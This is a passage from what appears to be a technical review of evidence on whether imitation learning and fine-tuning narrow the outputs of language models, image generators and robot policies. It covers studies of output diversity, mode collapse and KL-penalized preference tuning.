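The proof compares a pair of draws from $p$ with a pair from $q$. The chance of a match can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two pairs, and by Pinsker's inequality that distance is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. Since the draws are independent, the KL divergence of a pair is twice that of a single draw, so the bound is the square root of the single-draw KL divergence. If that divergence is 0.01, the chance of a match differs by at most 0.1.

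The bound is useful for short outputs, such as a single token or a survey answer. Over a long text, the KL divergence easily exceeds 1, and the bound is then uninformative because collision probabilities never differ by more than 1. Collision probability also barely changes when a rare behavior is lost. Dropping a behavior that makes up 1 percent of the data raises it only from 0.98 to 1. The bound is therefore consistent with the graph-search result of the previous section, in which coverage of rare paths got worse while the fit improved.

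### Language models before and after tuning

The output of base models seems to be a little less varied than their training data. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) studied OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three families of open models with public training text. They gave each model the first three to five tokens of passages from that text, had it write the next two to four, and compared the variety of these continuations with that of the originals. They measured variety with a form of entropy that discounts variety already present in the openings and can be converted to an effective number of distinguishable outputs.

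For OLMo, the number was 339 in the training text and 297 in the model's samples, even when the researchers sampled without cutting off unlikely tokens. The figures were 263 and 242 for Pythia, and 260 and 239 for GPT-Neo. The models' numbers were therefore about 8 to 12 percent lower than those of their training data. Always choosing the most likely token widened the gap, lowering OLMo's figure to 219, but that further drop is due to the sampling method rather than the base model.

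This is evidence against perfect imitation. It is weaker evidence for the first premise, which is true only if the shortfall grows with the data. Continuations of two to four tokens also show little about a model's strategies or attitudes. Wu and Farnia also propose a repair that generates several continuations for each opening and gives more weight to the less typical ones. It needs no retraining because it uses outputs the model already produces.

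*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of scale. It compares the released base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 3, 14 and 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1, 3, 8 and 70 billion). Instruction tuning is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labeled every story with a single word for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the narrative structure. The diversity score is the semantic entropy of these labels, averaged over the attributes.

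Larger base models wrote more diverse stories, but larger tuned models wrote less diverse ones. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, raised their diversity scores but left them well below the base models. The only exception to the downward trend was Llama, whose diversity stayed roughly constant with size when it was asked for several stories in one conversation.

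The two models in each same-size pair share an architecture and pretraining data, so the drop between them must come from post-training. Imitation may not explain the whole drop, because the developers also used preference tuning on the released models. Springer and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with supervised fine-tuning as the only post-training. These had 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and were pretrained on 12, 20 and 50 billion tokens respectively. The base models scored 8.24, 8.47 and 8.56 for story diversity, and 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88 after fine-tuning. Model size and data grew together, so it is unclear which of them raised the base scores, but there is no sign that more pretraining narrowed the base models.

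More fine-tuning examples did reduce diversity. Models that fit their fine-tuning data more closely, measured by the likelihood they gave to held-out examples, wrote less varied stories. Supervised fine-tuning is imitation training, so this is a case of more imitation data narrowing a policy. It also fits the mug example, because the fine-tuning set covers fewer kinds of story than the web does, and a model that learns the set more thoroughly becomes more limited to those kinds. Larger models fit the set more closely, which may explain why they lose more diversity.

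A controlled experiment supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned their largest model on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal shares. The topics in the model's output were more varied when the set covered more topics. Because the sets were all the same size, only their variety can explain the difference.

*NoveltyBench* had found the reversal in tuned models a year earlier, but did not include base models for comparison. It drew ten answers to each of 1,100 open-ended prompts and counted two as distinct if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Google's Gemma 2 gave an average of 5.66 distinct answers at 2 billion parameters, 3.25 at 9 billion and 3.03 at 27 billion. Among Meta's Llama 3 models, the average fell from 6.74 at 1 billion parameters to 2.49 at 70 billion, then rose to 3.20 at 405 billion.

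Some of that variety comes from poor answers. On a second score, which also counts quality, the smallest Llama got 2.81 out of 10, below the 8-billion-parameter model's 3.76. But the smallest Gemma beat its larger siblings on this score too, with 4.63 against 3.77 for the largest, so poor answers cannot explain the whole difference. The pattern also has exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which gave slightly more distinct answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

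### Annotation-anchored training

If fine-tuning narrows a model by teaching it which kinds of answer to give, then it should be possible to teach only how to give them. Springer and colleagues built a training method around this idea. Let $z$ stand for the broad content of a response, such as its topic and setting, and $y$ for its text. A model that answers prompt $x$ in effect chooses $z$ and then writes $y$. Annotation-anchored training aims for

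$$P(y\mid x)=\int R(z\mid x)\,Q^{*}(y\mid x,z)\,dz,$$

where $R$, the choice of content, comes from pretraining and $Q^{*}$, the way of writing it up, comes from fine-tuning.

To separate the two, the researchers write the content out as text. Before pretraining, another language model reads each passage and puts short tags in front of it, such as its topic, location and the people involved. The new model trains on the tags and passages together, so it learns to predict likely tags and to write passages that match them. The fine-tuning examples also have tags between the prompt and the response, but the training loss ignores them, so fine-tuning doesn't directly teach the model which tags to prefer. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes some tags, then a response that follows them, and the user sees only the response.

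The 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 8.30 for story diversity, compared with 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.56 for the ordinary base model. It therefore recovered about 85 percent of the diversity lost in ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest model recovered roughly 73 percent and the middle one roughly 56 percent. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3 percent with the new method and 62.4 percent without it.

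The method works less well when it is applied only after ordinary pretraining. When the researchers tried this on a 1-billion-parameter model, diversity reached 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full procedure and 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. Skipping the tags during generation also reduced diversity, from 8.30 to 7.01 in the largest model, with the same weights. So this model still had the wider range available even when its answers were narrow, and it could produce that range when it wrote out a plan first.

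These tests mostly concern stories and open-ended conversation. The researchers suggest that tags could describe proof strategies in mathematics, but they leave that to future work.

### Fine-tuning on varied data

If fine-tuned models take on the variety of their data, fine-tuning on varied data should make a repetitive model less repetitive. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. They gave four small instruction-tuned models a demographic profile and a survey question. They then compared how often two of a model's answers agreed and how often two real respondents from that demographic group did.

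Before fine-tuning, three of the four models gave far too repetitive answers, with median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on individual people's answers. After more than about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10 percent of the human level for all four models on all three surveys.

The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it worse, with a collision ratio of 2.22 on the General Social Survey, before it recovered. A developer who stopped at that point would have concluded that fine-tuning narrows models.

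Using a collection of accepted human solutions to coding problems, the researchers compared the structure of programs after removing differences in names and formatting. Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models produced more varied solutions than humans did, and both Gemma models produced less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level, reducing variety in the Qwen models and increasing it in the Gemma models.

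These results are compatible with the collapse in storytelling because the data differ. A survey dataset holds many people's answers to the same question, including unpopular ones, while an instruction dataset usually has one polished response per prompt. In both cases the model moves toward its training data, so we cannot predict from the number of examples alone whether it will narrow.

A model can match the human collision rate without giving the right answers. As in the mug example, two policies can be equally repetitive but keep different rare behaviors. Each median also covers thousands of pairings of a question with a demographic group, so a minority view can vanish from some of them without the median showing it.

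Repeating a behavior in the same settings can also limit a model by tying the behavior to those settings. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) isolated this effect in tiny transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence placed one of 100 "facts" (fixed pairs of tokens) inside one of ten background templates. They varied how many templates each fact appeared in while keeping the number of training steps fixed.

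All the models eventually learned the facts in their familiar templates. When each fact had appeared in very few templates, some models did not learn to complete it in new ones within the experiment's 30,000 training steps. Models trained on more varied data learned more slowly at first, then overtook those trained on less varied data. If this carries over to large models, another thousand examples of politeness in customer-service chats may do little to make a model polite elsewhere.

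### Fragile weights without narrower outputs

Longer pretraining can also make a model easier to damage without making its outputs less varied. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in pretraining and gave each the same kind of instruction tuning.

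The base model kept improving with more pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 percent on an instruction-following test and about 2 percent on a test of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token version fell to the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter version did not decline in this way at up to 3 trillion tokens.

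To find the cause, the researchers trained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise harmed models with longer pretraining more. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step) had a similar effect. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile. Later, it can become fragile faster than it improves, so more pretraining leaves a worse model after fine-tuning.

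*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the fragility to the usual practice of shrinking the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. This lets the model settle in a sharp region, where small changes to the weights cause large changes in the loss. The theory comes from simpler networks, in which sharpness tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ for a learning rate $\eta$. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the sharpness at which training can remain stable.

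SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, provided a useful test because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then reduced it. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the reduction began. The amount the model forgot during later fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The number of tokens alone would not explain this sudden change.

Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation, and most of their experiments used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The token count may also matter more than their account suggests, because in the earlier small-scale experiments every model's learning rate was fully reduced, and the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. Under either explanation, the practical advice is to use the smallest fine-tuning steps that still teach the task. Developers can also end pretraining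 with a higher learning rate or shorten the period over which it declines.

Neither study measured the variety of a model's outputs, so neither supports the first premise. Fragility may even make a model easier to change, since Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as quicker to learn new features and to forget old ones. The risk to alignment is that teaching a preference damages something else the model has learned. Smaller steps reduce the damage but can limit how much the model learns.

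### Image generators

There is less evidence on image generators. To test the first premise, researchers would need to train the same generator on smaller and larger samples of the same images and measure the variety of its output. None of the studies below does this. Most compare released models that differ in size, data, filtering and later tuning at once.

In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested whether image models respond to a plain prompt, such as one for a table in a living room, with tables of different colors and materials. They also tested whether the models can produce a particular kind, such as a metal table, on request. The test covered 30 everyday objects, and another model judged which attributes appeared in each picture. A diversity score of 1 would mean that every attribute appeared equally often under the plain prompts.

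| Model | Parameters | Diversity by default | Ability on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Larger models were slightly less varied by default and generally better at producing what the prompt asked for, though this ability dropped in the largest model. For Flow-Int, turning up guidance, a sampling setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, lowered the diversity score from 0.839 to 0.802, which is more than the difference between the smallest and largest models.

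The two measures correspond to different versions of the narrowing argument. When asked for an airplane, all four models nearly always drew a passenger jet, but some drew military aircraft well when the prompt asked for them. With those models, a user who wants a military airplane can ask for one instead of waiting for one to appear by chance. But prompting doesn't always work. All the models struggled to draw a bed without pillows, and one drew birds with closed wings by default but often failed to do so on request.

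Teotia and colleagues also had access to the training data for one version of Flow-Int. Attributes common in its training images tended to be common in its output, with a correlation of 0.85, so the model's tendencies came mostly from its data. There were exceptions, such as flying birds, which were fairly frequent in the data but rare in the output.

Captions can narrow a model's output even when the training images are varied. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measured 12 image models and found less variety in the stronger ones. In a typical case, 98 percent of cookies came out round. The researchers attribute much of the problem to training captions that leave details out. If people write "star-shaped cookie" for the unusual ones and just "cookie" for the rest, a model that imitates this data faithfully will draw round cookies when the prompt is just "cookie". Adding more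 pictures captioned the same way would not change this.

Comparisons across years also suggest that newer image models produce less variety. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained image classifiers on pictures generated by thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025, then tested the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompts were plain class names, accuracy fell with newer generators, even though these made better-looking pictures and followed prompts more closely. The researchers also measured what share of real images had a generated image nearby in a space of visual features. They concluded that newer models concentrate on a narrow range of attractive pictures.

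Larger datasets could have caused that decline, but so could filtering, tuning toward attractive pictures or changes in architecture. Poor texture in the newer models also accounts for part of the drop in accuracy. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) uses human raters instead of automatic measures and also reports that current models often produce homogeneous pictures, but it does not identify the cause. Wu and Farnia come closer to testing imitation because they compare generators with their training datasets, ImageNet and MS-COCO. They found the same kind of shortfall as in language models.

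Developers often filter their data as they scale. *WeLM-Image* (2026), for example, started with about 5 billion images and kept about 0.6 billion. A filtered collection can be far larger than an older one and still lack whole categories of images.

*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares two copies of a small image generator that differed in little besides the filtering of their training data. Each was trained for 1.6 million steps. One used about 1.18 billion deduplicated web images. The other used the 43 percent of those images that passed additional checks for size, shape, brightness, color saturation, watermarks and a natural appearance.

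The filtered model did worse on most measures. The statistical distance between its pictures and a reference set of web images was 3.22, compared with 2.41 for the other model, and the filtered model did worse on this measure at all 32 checkpoints. The report treats the measure as only indicative, since it may not fairly compare models trained on different datasets. Another limitation is that each dataset had only one training run.

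On a broader test called OneIG, the model's average score fell from 0.436 to 0.348, and its score for written text in pictures fell from 0.524 to 0.118. OneIG averages five scores, so text accounts for more than 90 percent of the decline. The other four, one of which measures diversity, lost only about 0.03 in total. By this test, the filter hardly changed the model's general variety but removed most of its ability to produce written text, probably because it discarded many posters, signs and screenshots. The developers dropped the filter. Doubling the number of images that passed it would have been unlikely to restore that ability.

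## Whether more demonstrations narrow robot policies

Robot policies often learn from tens or hundreds of demonstrations, and a camera almost never records exactly the same scene twice. The data therefore tend to show one action per situation, even where people would have acted in several ways. Policies trained on such data often show a narrower range of behavior than the people they imitate. Most of the evidence suggests that this results from too little data or from how the policy is trained, rather than from too many demonstrations.

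### Actions that a clone never tries

Wagenmaker and colleagues say a policy has demonstrator action coverage if it gives every action at least some positive fraction $\gamma$ of the probability that the demonstrator gives it. Standard cloning loses this property whenever the recordings miss an action that the demonstrator sometimes takes. This can happen even with a large dataset, because a task passes through many situations, and one that comes up in only three of a hundred demonstrations is covered as poorly as if there were only three demonstrations.

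To show that this can make later training fail, Wagenmaker and colleagues construct an example with two environments and one demonstrator. With fewer than 50 demonstrations, for example, there is at least an even chance that no reweighting of the clone's actions will come within 0.001 of the demonstrator's expected reward. The clone's own attempts also can't be used to tell which of the two environments it is in, so no learning method that relies on them can do well in both, however many attempts it gets.

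A simple repair is to make the clone act at random some of the time. This restores the missing actions but can make them very slow to find. With $S$ situations, $H$ steps per task and $T$ demonstrations, the clone's expected shortfall from the demonstrator is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^2 S\log T}{T}.$$

In the worst case, a policy that meets this standard can act at random only about that often, and $\gamma$ is smaller still because the random actions are spread over all the robot's possible actions. A larger dataset can therefore make an action it still misses slower to find, because a better clone can take fewer random actions. This is the closest their theory comes to the first premise.

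Their fix, posterior behavioral cloning, adds variety only where the data leave the demonstrator's behavior uncertain. It mixes a little of the uniform-prior policy from the previous section into the clone. That policy averages over all the demonstrators that could have produced the recordings. In situations that appear only a few times in the data, the clone may well be wrong, so extra variety does little harm. The two policies nearly agree in situations that appear often, so mixing them changes little there.

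They prove that the mixture keeps the clone's performance guarantee and, with $A$ possible actions and $H$ steps, reaches a $\gamma$ of roughly $1/(A+H)$ for the less common actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten possible grips and a task of 20 steps, finding one of the demonstrator's less common grips would take about 30 times as many samples from the mixture as from the demonstrator. No method with the same performance guarantee can reach a $\gamma$ much above $1/A$.

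### Posterior cloning on robots

Real motor commands are continuous, so counting actions doesn't work. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train a set of simple predictors, each on a different random resampling of the demonstrations. They add more noise to the recorded actions where the predictors disagree, then train a diffusion policy on the noisy actions. In a simplified case with a known demonstrator variance $\sigma^2$, the added variance after $T$ demonstrations is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+T)$. For $\sigma=1$, that is 0.5 after one demonstration and about 0.01 after a hundred, so the method approaches ordinary cloning as data accumulate.

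They tested it with three ways of improving a finished policy. The simplest is best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ candidate actions at each step and takes the one rated highest by a second network trained on practice attempts. The table shows success rates before and after this procedure, with 2,000 practice attempts in simulation and 100 on a real arm.

| Task | Clone before | Posterior before | Clone after | Posterior after |
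|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated kitchen tasks | 22% | 24% | 36% | 63% |
| Simulated lifting | 71% | 70% | 68% | 81% |
| Simulated peg task ("Square") | 18% | 18% | 54% | 57% |
| Real arm, corn into a pot | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Real arm, picking up a banana | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The gain on the kitchen tasks is large, and the two policies started from nearly the same success rate. Adding the same amount of noise in every situation raised success to 48 percent, so about two fifths of the gain came from noise of any kind. The real-arm policies learned from only ten demonstrations of the corn task, and the theory predicts the most benefit when demonstrations are few. However, 20 trials give only a rough estimate of that benefit.

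Another experiment on the lifting task used one policy for practice and the other for the final actions. Success was 83 percent when the clone practiced and the posterior policy supplied the final actions, and 29 percent when the roles were reversed. At least in this setting, the benefit came from having more actions to choose from at the end rather than from more varied practice.

Adding noise to a recorded handle grip mostly produces other handle grips and is unlikely to produce a rim grip, so the method may do little for behaviors far from everything in the recordings. Other groups have also had mixed results with it. Sun and colleagues found that it preserved pass@10 better than ordinary cloning but lowered pass@1 on some tasks. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a simulated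 truck-unloading task, the method widened the policy only slightly and the policy succeeded far less often before any search.

*TMRL* (2026) describes a related method that adds noise to the policy's observations instead of its actions. At full noise, the policy's output no longer depends on the scene, and it draws from all the actions in its training data. Reinforcement learning then sets the amount of noise. Sun and colleagues tried the pretraining half of this method on five simulated tasks, where both pass@10 and pass@1 often fell as training went on. The method relies on the image encoder placing scenes that call for similar actions near one another, and they suspect that theirs did not.

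### Balanced demonstrations and one direction

A policy can also lose a behavior that makes up half of its data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* with Push-T, a standard test in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They started the block half a turn away from the target, so that turning it clockwise or counterclockwise worked equally well. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so each training batch had equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise turns.

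Ten policies trained from different random seeds each ran 50 times. On average, a policy turned the block in its favored direction 97.6 percent of the time, and eight of the ten never used the other direction. The favored direction varied from seed to seed, so the cause was not a bias in the task.

Diffusion sampling did not cause the trained policies' narrow range of movements. The researchers computed an ideal denoiser directly from the recorded movements, without training a network, and ran it with the same sampling steps. It produced both directions about equally often. From 256 noise samples, its outputs matched 174 different recorded movements, compared with an average of 2.6 for the trained policies.

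Their explanation starts with training, which pairs each movement with random noise chosen independently of it. Under enough noise, a clockwise and a counterclockwise movement can look almost the same, so the best prediction is their average. As the noise decreases during sampling, the network has to switch from this average to one direction. A robot's movement consists of relatively few numbers, and movements in different directions can lie close together, so they stay hard to tell apart through much of the process. If the network doesn't learn a sharp enough switch, a small accidental bias can pull nearly every sample toward the same direction.

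To test this, Zhang and colleagues shifted the noisy input from one direction toward the other and measured how much the predicted movement changed. At the noise level where the directions begin to separate, the change was 4.29 for the ideal denoiser and 0.24 for the trained policies.

The remedy changes only the pairing. In each batch, an algorithm assigns the noise samples $\epsilon_j$ to the rescaled movements $\tilde a_i$ so as to minimize the total distance between them:

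$$\min_{\text{pairings }\rho}\ \sum_i \lVert \tilde a_i-\epsilon_{\rho(i)}\rVert .$$

Clockwise movements then tend to receive noise from one region and counterclockwise movements from another, so the starting noise helps determine the direction. The method needs no direction labels, and the robot samples its actions as before. The measured change rose to 1.93, and the robot took the less favored direction in 35 percent of attempts, up from 2.4 percent. It still covered about 95 percent of the target with the block.

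In other tests, the new pairing made behavior more varied but lowered success rates. In two simulated tasks with four valid strategies each, the standard policies never used one of the four. The new pairing restored it, but overall success fell from 100 to 93 percent in one task and from 87 to 73 percent in the other, where the restored strategy worked only 40 percent of the time. On a real humanoid robot, the standard policy used the same arm in every attempt at each of two tasks. With the new pairing, the robot used each arm half the time, but success fell from 75 to 60 percent in one task and from 100 to 90 percent in the other. The humanoid tests compared only one trained policy of each kind per task.

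The remedy's success supports the explanation, although it doesn't rule out other causes. It is also good evidence that imitation can make a policy narrower than its data, which the first premise requires. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard policies became more one-sided as training continued on the same demonstrations, but they did not vary the number of demonstrations.

The directions that individual policies lost were also still present across the group of ten, since different seeds favored different directions. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) similarly reports that actions from one policy clustered tightly, while those from three policies trained separately on identical data spread more widely. A developer worried about lost behaviors could therefore train several policies on the same demonstrations and use all of them in later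 tuning.

### Whether robot policies have modes to lose

Many roboticists adopted diffusion policies expecting these policies to keep several ways of doing a task. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) questioned whether they do this on common benchmarks. The researchers compared policies that generate a distribution of actions with policies that predict a single action, using the same network designs for both. Across 28 benchmarks, the single-action policies did about as well on most tasks and fell behind mainly on those that needed high precision.

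The researchers then looked for separate clusters of actions in three situations where they seemed most likely: a Push-T scene in which left and right were equivalent, a kitchen scene with several possible first steps, and a point in a tool-hanging task where human demonstrators had paused for different lengths of time. The sampled actions formed a single cluster in each case, and in Push-T they all went to the same side.

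Another test replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which made little difference. If the samples had included two distinct grips, averaging them would usually have spoiled the lift.

| Task | Success with random samples | Success with the average action |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool hanging | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Together with the clusters, these numbers are good evidence that most of the probability was in one mode. The numbers alone don't rule out a second mode, because averaging would also do little harm if that mode were very rare.

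Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. If no two recordings show quite the same scene, a policy can fit them all by choosing one action per scene and switching abruptly when the scene changes slightly. In the kitchen task, even policies with no randomness completed the steps in many different orders across 1,000 runs, because small differences in the scene led to different choices.

Tests that return a robot to one fixed scene miss variation between scenes that matters for alignment. A household robot might always lift an object by the handle in one kitchen and by the rim in another. Sampling a thousand times in the first kitchen would never produce a rim lift, but an owner could still reward rim lifts in the second, and the preference might carry over to the first.

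Chew Chia and colleagues tested the sparse-data explanation by varying how many actions they recorded for each situation. In an artificial task with four equally good kinds of action, they spread 1,000 recorded actions evenly over 1,000, 100 or 10 situations. With one action per situation, the policy memorized that action and produced only that kind in that situation, even over many samples. With a hundred per situation, it used all four kinds about equally.

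They then increased the ordinary dataset, which had one action per situation, a hundredfold to 100,000 recordings. The policy now matched those trained on several actions per situation. It no longer copied individual recordings and had learned what similar situations had in common. In this test, more demonstrations restored the lost modes, the opposite of what the first premise implies. But the task was very simple, with 16 numbers describing each situation, and the demonstrator used all four kinds of action across the full range of situations.

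For truck unloading, Chew Chia and colleagues repeatedly reset the simulator to the same state and had a scripted demonstrator produce ten different continuations. With the same number of training examples, the resulting policy was more varied than the standard one and did much better when a search chose among its samples. In one scene, its ten samples reached three of the four possible grasps, while all ten from the standard policy approached the same one. Collecting the data took about 30 times as much computing as usual. The method would also be awkward with human demonstrators, who would have to repeat each moment of the task from exactly the same position.

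Sparse data alone probably can't explain the Push-T collapse. Zhang and colleagues had recordings of both directions for the same scene, and their ideal denoiser recovered both from those recordings, but their trained networks did not. Chew Chia and colleagues found that their networks kept several modes when the data showed them together. The tasks and training schedules differ too much to say why the two results differ.

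Showing that scaling removes a robot policy's modes requires a comparison with a policy trained on less data. If a policy trained on 200 demonstrations already has one mode per scene, finding one mode after 20,000 demonstrations is no evidence that the extra data removed any. Success rates can't show whether modes were lost either, because a robot can succeed every time by doing the same thing.

### More passes over the same recordings

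Among forms of scaling, longer training on a fixed dataset most clearly narrows robot policies. Sun and colleagues trained diffusion policies on 200 demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks and measured pass@k from fixed starting positions. Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger $k$. Late in training, pass@1 could keep rising while pass@k at large $k$ fell.

Suppose a robot succeeds half the time from an easy starting position and a tenth of the time from a hard one. Further training raises its success rate from the easy position to 90 percent and lowers its rate from the hard one to 1 percent. Average success rises from 30 to about 46 percent, but pass@32, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, falls from 98 to 64 percent when averaged over the two positions, because the robot now usually fails all 32 attempts from the hard position. Sun and colleagues observed this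 pattern in a threading task, where the share of starting positions with no successes and the share with many successes both rose late in training.

The researchers tested for memorization by training two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and showing both the same new scenes. The policies' predictions first became more alike and later drifted apart, with each policy's predictions moving closer to its own training set. Keeping the learning rate constant did not prevent the decline in pass@10. A lower constant rate delayed both that decline and the improvement in pass@1.

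The loss affected later training. On all the simulated tasks, one form of reinforcement learning worked better when it started from an earlier checkpoint than from the last one, although the two had similar pass@1. With another form, which adjusts the whole policy, starting from the earlier checkpoint worked better on four of five tasks. The same decline appeared in a larger robot model trained on 65 tasks, and there supervised fine-tuning also worked better from the earlier checkpoint.

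With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 200, the late decline was generally smaller and in several cases began later. Sun and colleagues caution that two dataset sizes are not enough for a scaling law, but the result points against the first premise, that more demonstrations narrow a policy. They also trained a second model to generate new pairs of scenes and actions, and adding these to the real recordings gave a similar benefit. In a three-piece assembly task, this raised pass@10 from below 0.1 to about 0.8. Reinforcement learning then reached more than 80 percent success, compared with almost none when it started from the ordinary policy.

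They also trained a real robot on 680 demonstrations of a harder version of Push-T and tested checkpoints five times from each of 20 starting positions. The checkpoint from epoch 46 beat the one from epoch 200 by 10 percent on pass@1 and 20 percent on pass@5.

Pass@k measures whether the robot succeeds, not how, so a robot that lifts every mug by the handle can get a perfect score. These experiments show a loss of useful attempts in difficult situations, which matters for tuning, but they do not show how many distinct strategies a policy kept.

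### Much larger datasets

Studies of larger robot datasets mostly measure success or prediction error. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports on more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 real-robot trials. The researchers trained policies to pour water and place a computer mouse, varying the number of environments, objects and demonstrations separately, then tested the policies in new places or with new objects.

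Let $Y$ be how far a policy's average score fell short of the maximum, and $X$ the number of training environments, objects or pairs of the two. The results roughly followed a power law,

$$Y=\beta X^{\alpha},$$

with a negative $\alpha$, so each doubling of $X$ reduced the shortfall by about the same proportion. Repeated demonstrations did not follow this pattern. With 16 environments and four objects in each, performance stopped improving at about 800 demonstrations, although the researchers had more than 6,400. Spreading the work over 32 environments, each with its own object and 50 demonstrations, gave success rates of about 90 percent in new environments.

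Repetition stopped helping, but it did not clearly make the policies worse. The demonstrations varied in places and objects rather than in how people acted, and the tests did not measure whether alternative ways of acting became less likely.

Larger and more varied collections also make robots easier to teach. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. On a real table-setting task absent from pretraining, a pretrained policy fine-tuned with 15 percent of the available demonstrations did better than one trained from scratch on all of them. In simulation, the researchers pretrained policies on a quarter, half, and all of their own tasks, then on all of them plus public data. Each expansion improved performance on new tasks after fine-tuning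 on a small set of demonstrations.

These results are evidence against the practical conclusion of the narrowing argument, at least when people can demonstrate the behavior they want. They are weaker evidence about preference ratings, because the robot has to produce a behavior before people can rate it.

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reports the same pattern at a far larger scale. The company trained its models on 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces. After fine-tuning, models pretrained on more data had lower prediction error on all 16 sets of tasks measured, and higher success rates on real robots in blind comparisons. Different people collected the fine-tuning data, in different environments from those used for pretraining.

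Generalist AI found that a model with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more training, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. This resembles a limit on how much a small network can learn. But the company measured improvement by prediction error, which does not show whether the small model had lost modes of behavior.

Generalist AI also compared eight pretraining mixtures, ranging from recordings of specific tasks to recordings in which people could do anything. For each model, it reported the prediction error and an estimate of reverse KL divergence, which is averaged over the policy's own samples. It concluded that models with low values on both tended to do better after supervised fine-tuning. It described models with high error but low divergence as more multimodal, and said this "can help" later reinforcement learning. The page includes no comparison of the mixtures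 after reinforcement learning, so this remains a hypothesis.

The divergence estimate is also a weak test for modes. It compares $M$ sampled actions $\hat a_m$ with a bell-shaped distribution around the single action $a^\star$ that someone recorded in that situation. When the distances between these actions are small compared with 1, the company's formula reduces to approximately

$$\tfrac12\left(\lVert \bar a-a^\star\rVert^2-V\right),$$

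where $\bar a$ is the average sampled action and $V$ is the samples' average squared distance from it. A larger spread lowers the estimate, whatever its shape. If the recording shows a handle grip, a policy that always copies it exactly scores zero, and so does one that splits its lifts evenly between the handle and a nearby second grip. A shaky policy that scatters around the handle scores lower than either, although it has only one mode. To tell useful variety from scatter, the company would need several recorded actions for the same situation.

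## How preference tuning reweights the starting model

The second premise is that tuning mostly reweights modes the base model already has. A short calculation supports this for the standard form of preference tuning by showing that the best possible policy is the starting policy multiplied by a weight for each output. But the weights can be so large that a behavior with a starting probability of one in a million becomes the most common one. Training rarely gets that far, because such a behavior almost never appears in the samples.

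### The best policy under a KL penalty

Preference tuning usually aims for high reward while charging the policy for moving away from where it started. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The starting policy is often a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

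This KL divergence averages over the tuned policy's own outputs, so the penalty is small for dropping a behavior and large for adopting a rare one. If a robot splits its lifts evenly between the handle and the body of a mug, switching to only the handle incurs a penalty of $0.69\beta$. Switching entirely to a grip with a starting probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of $13.8\beta$.

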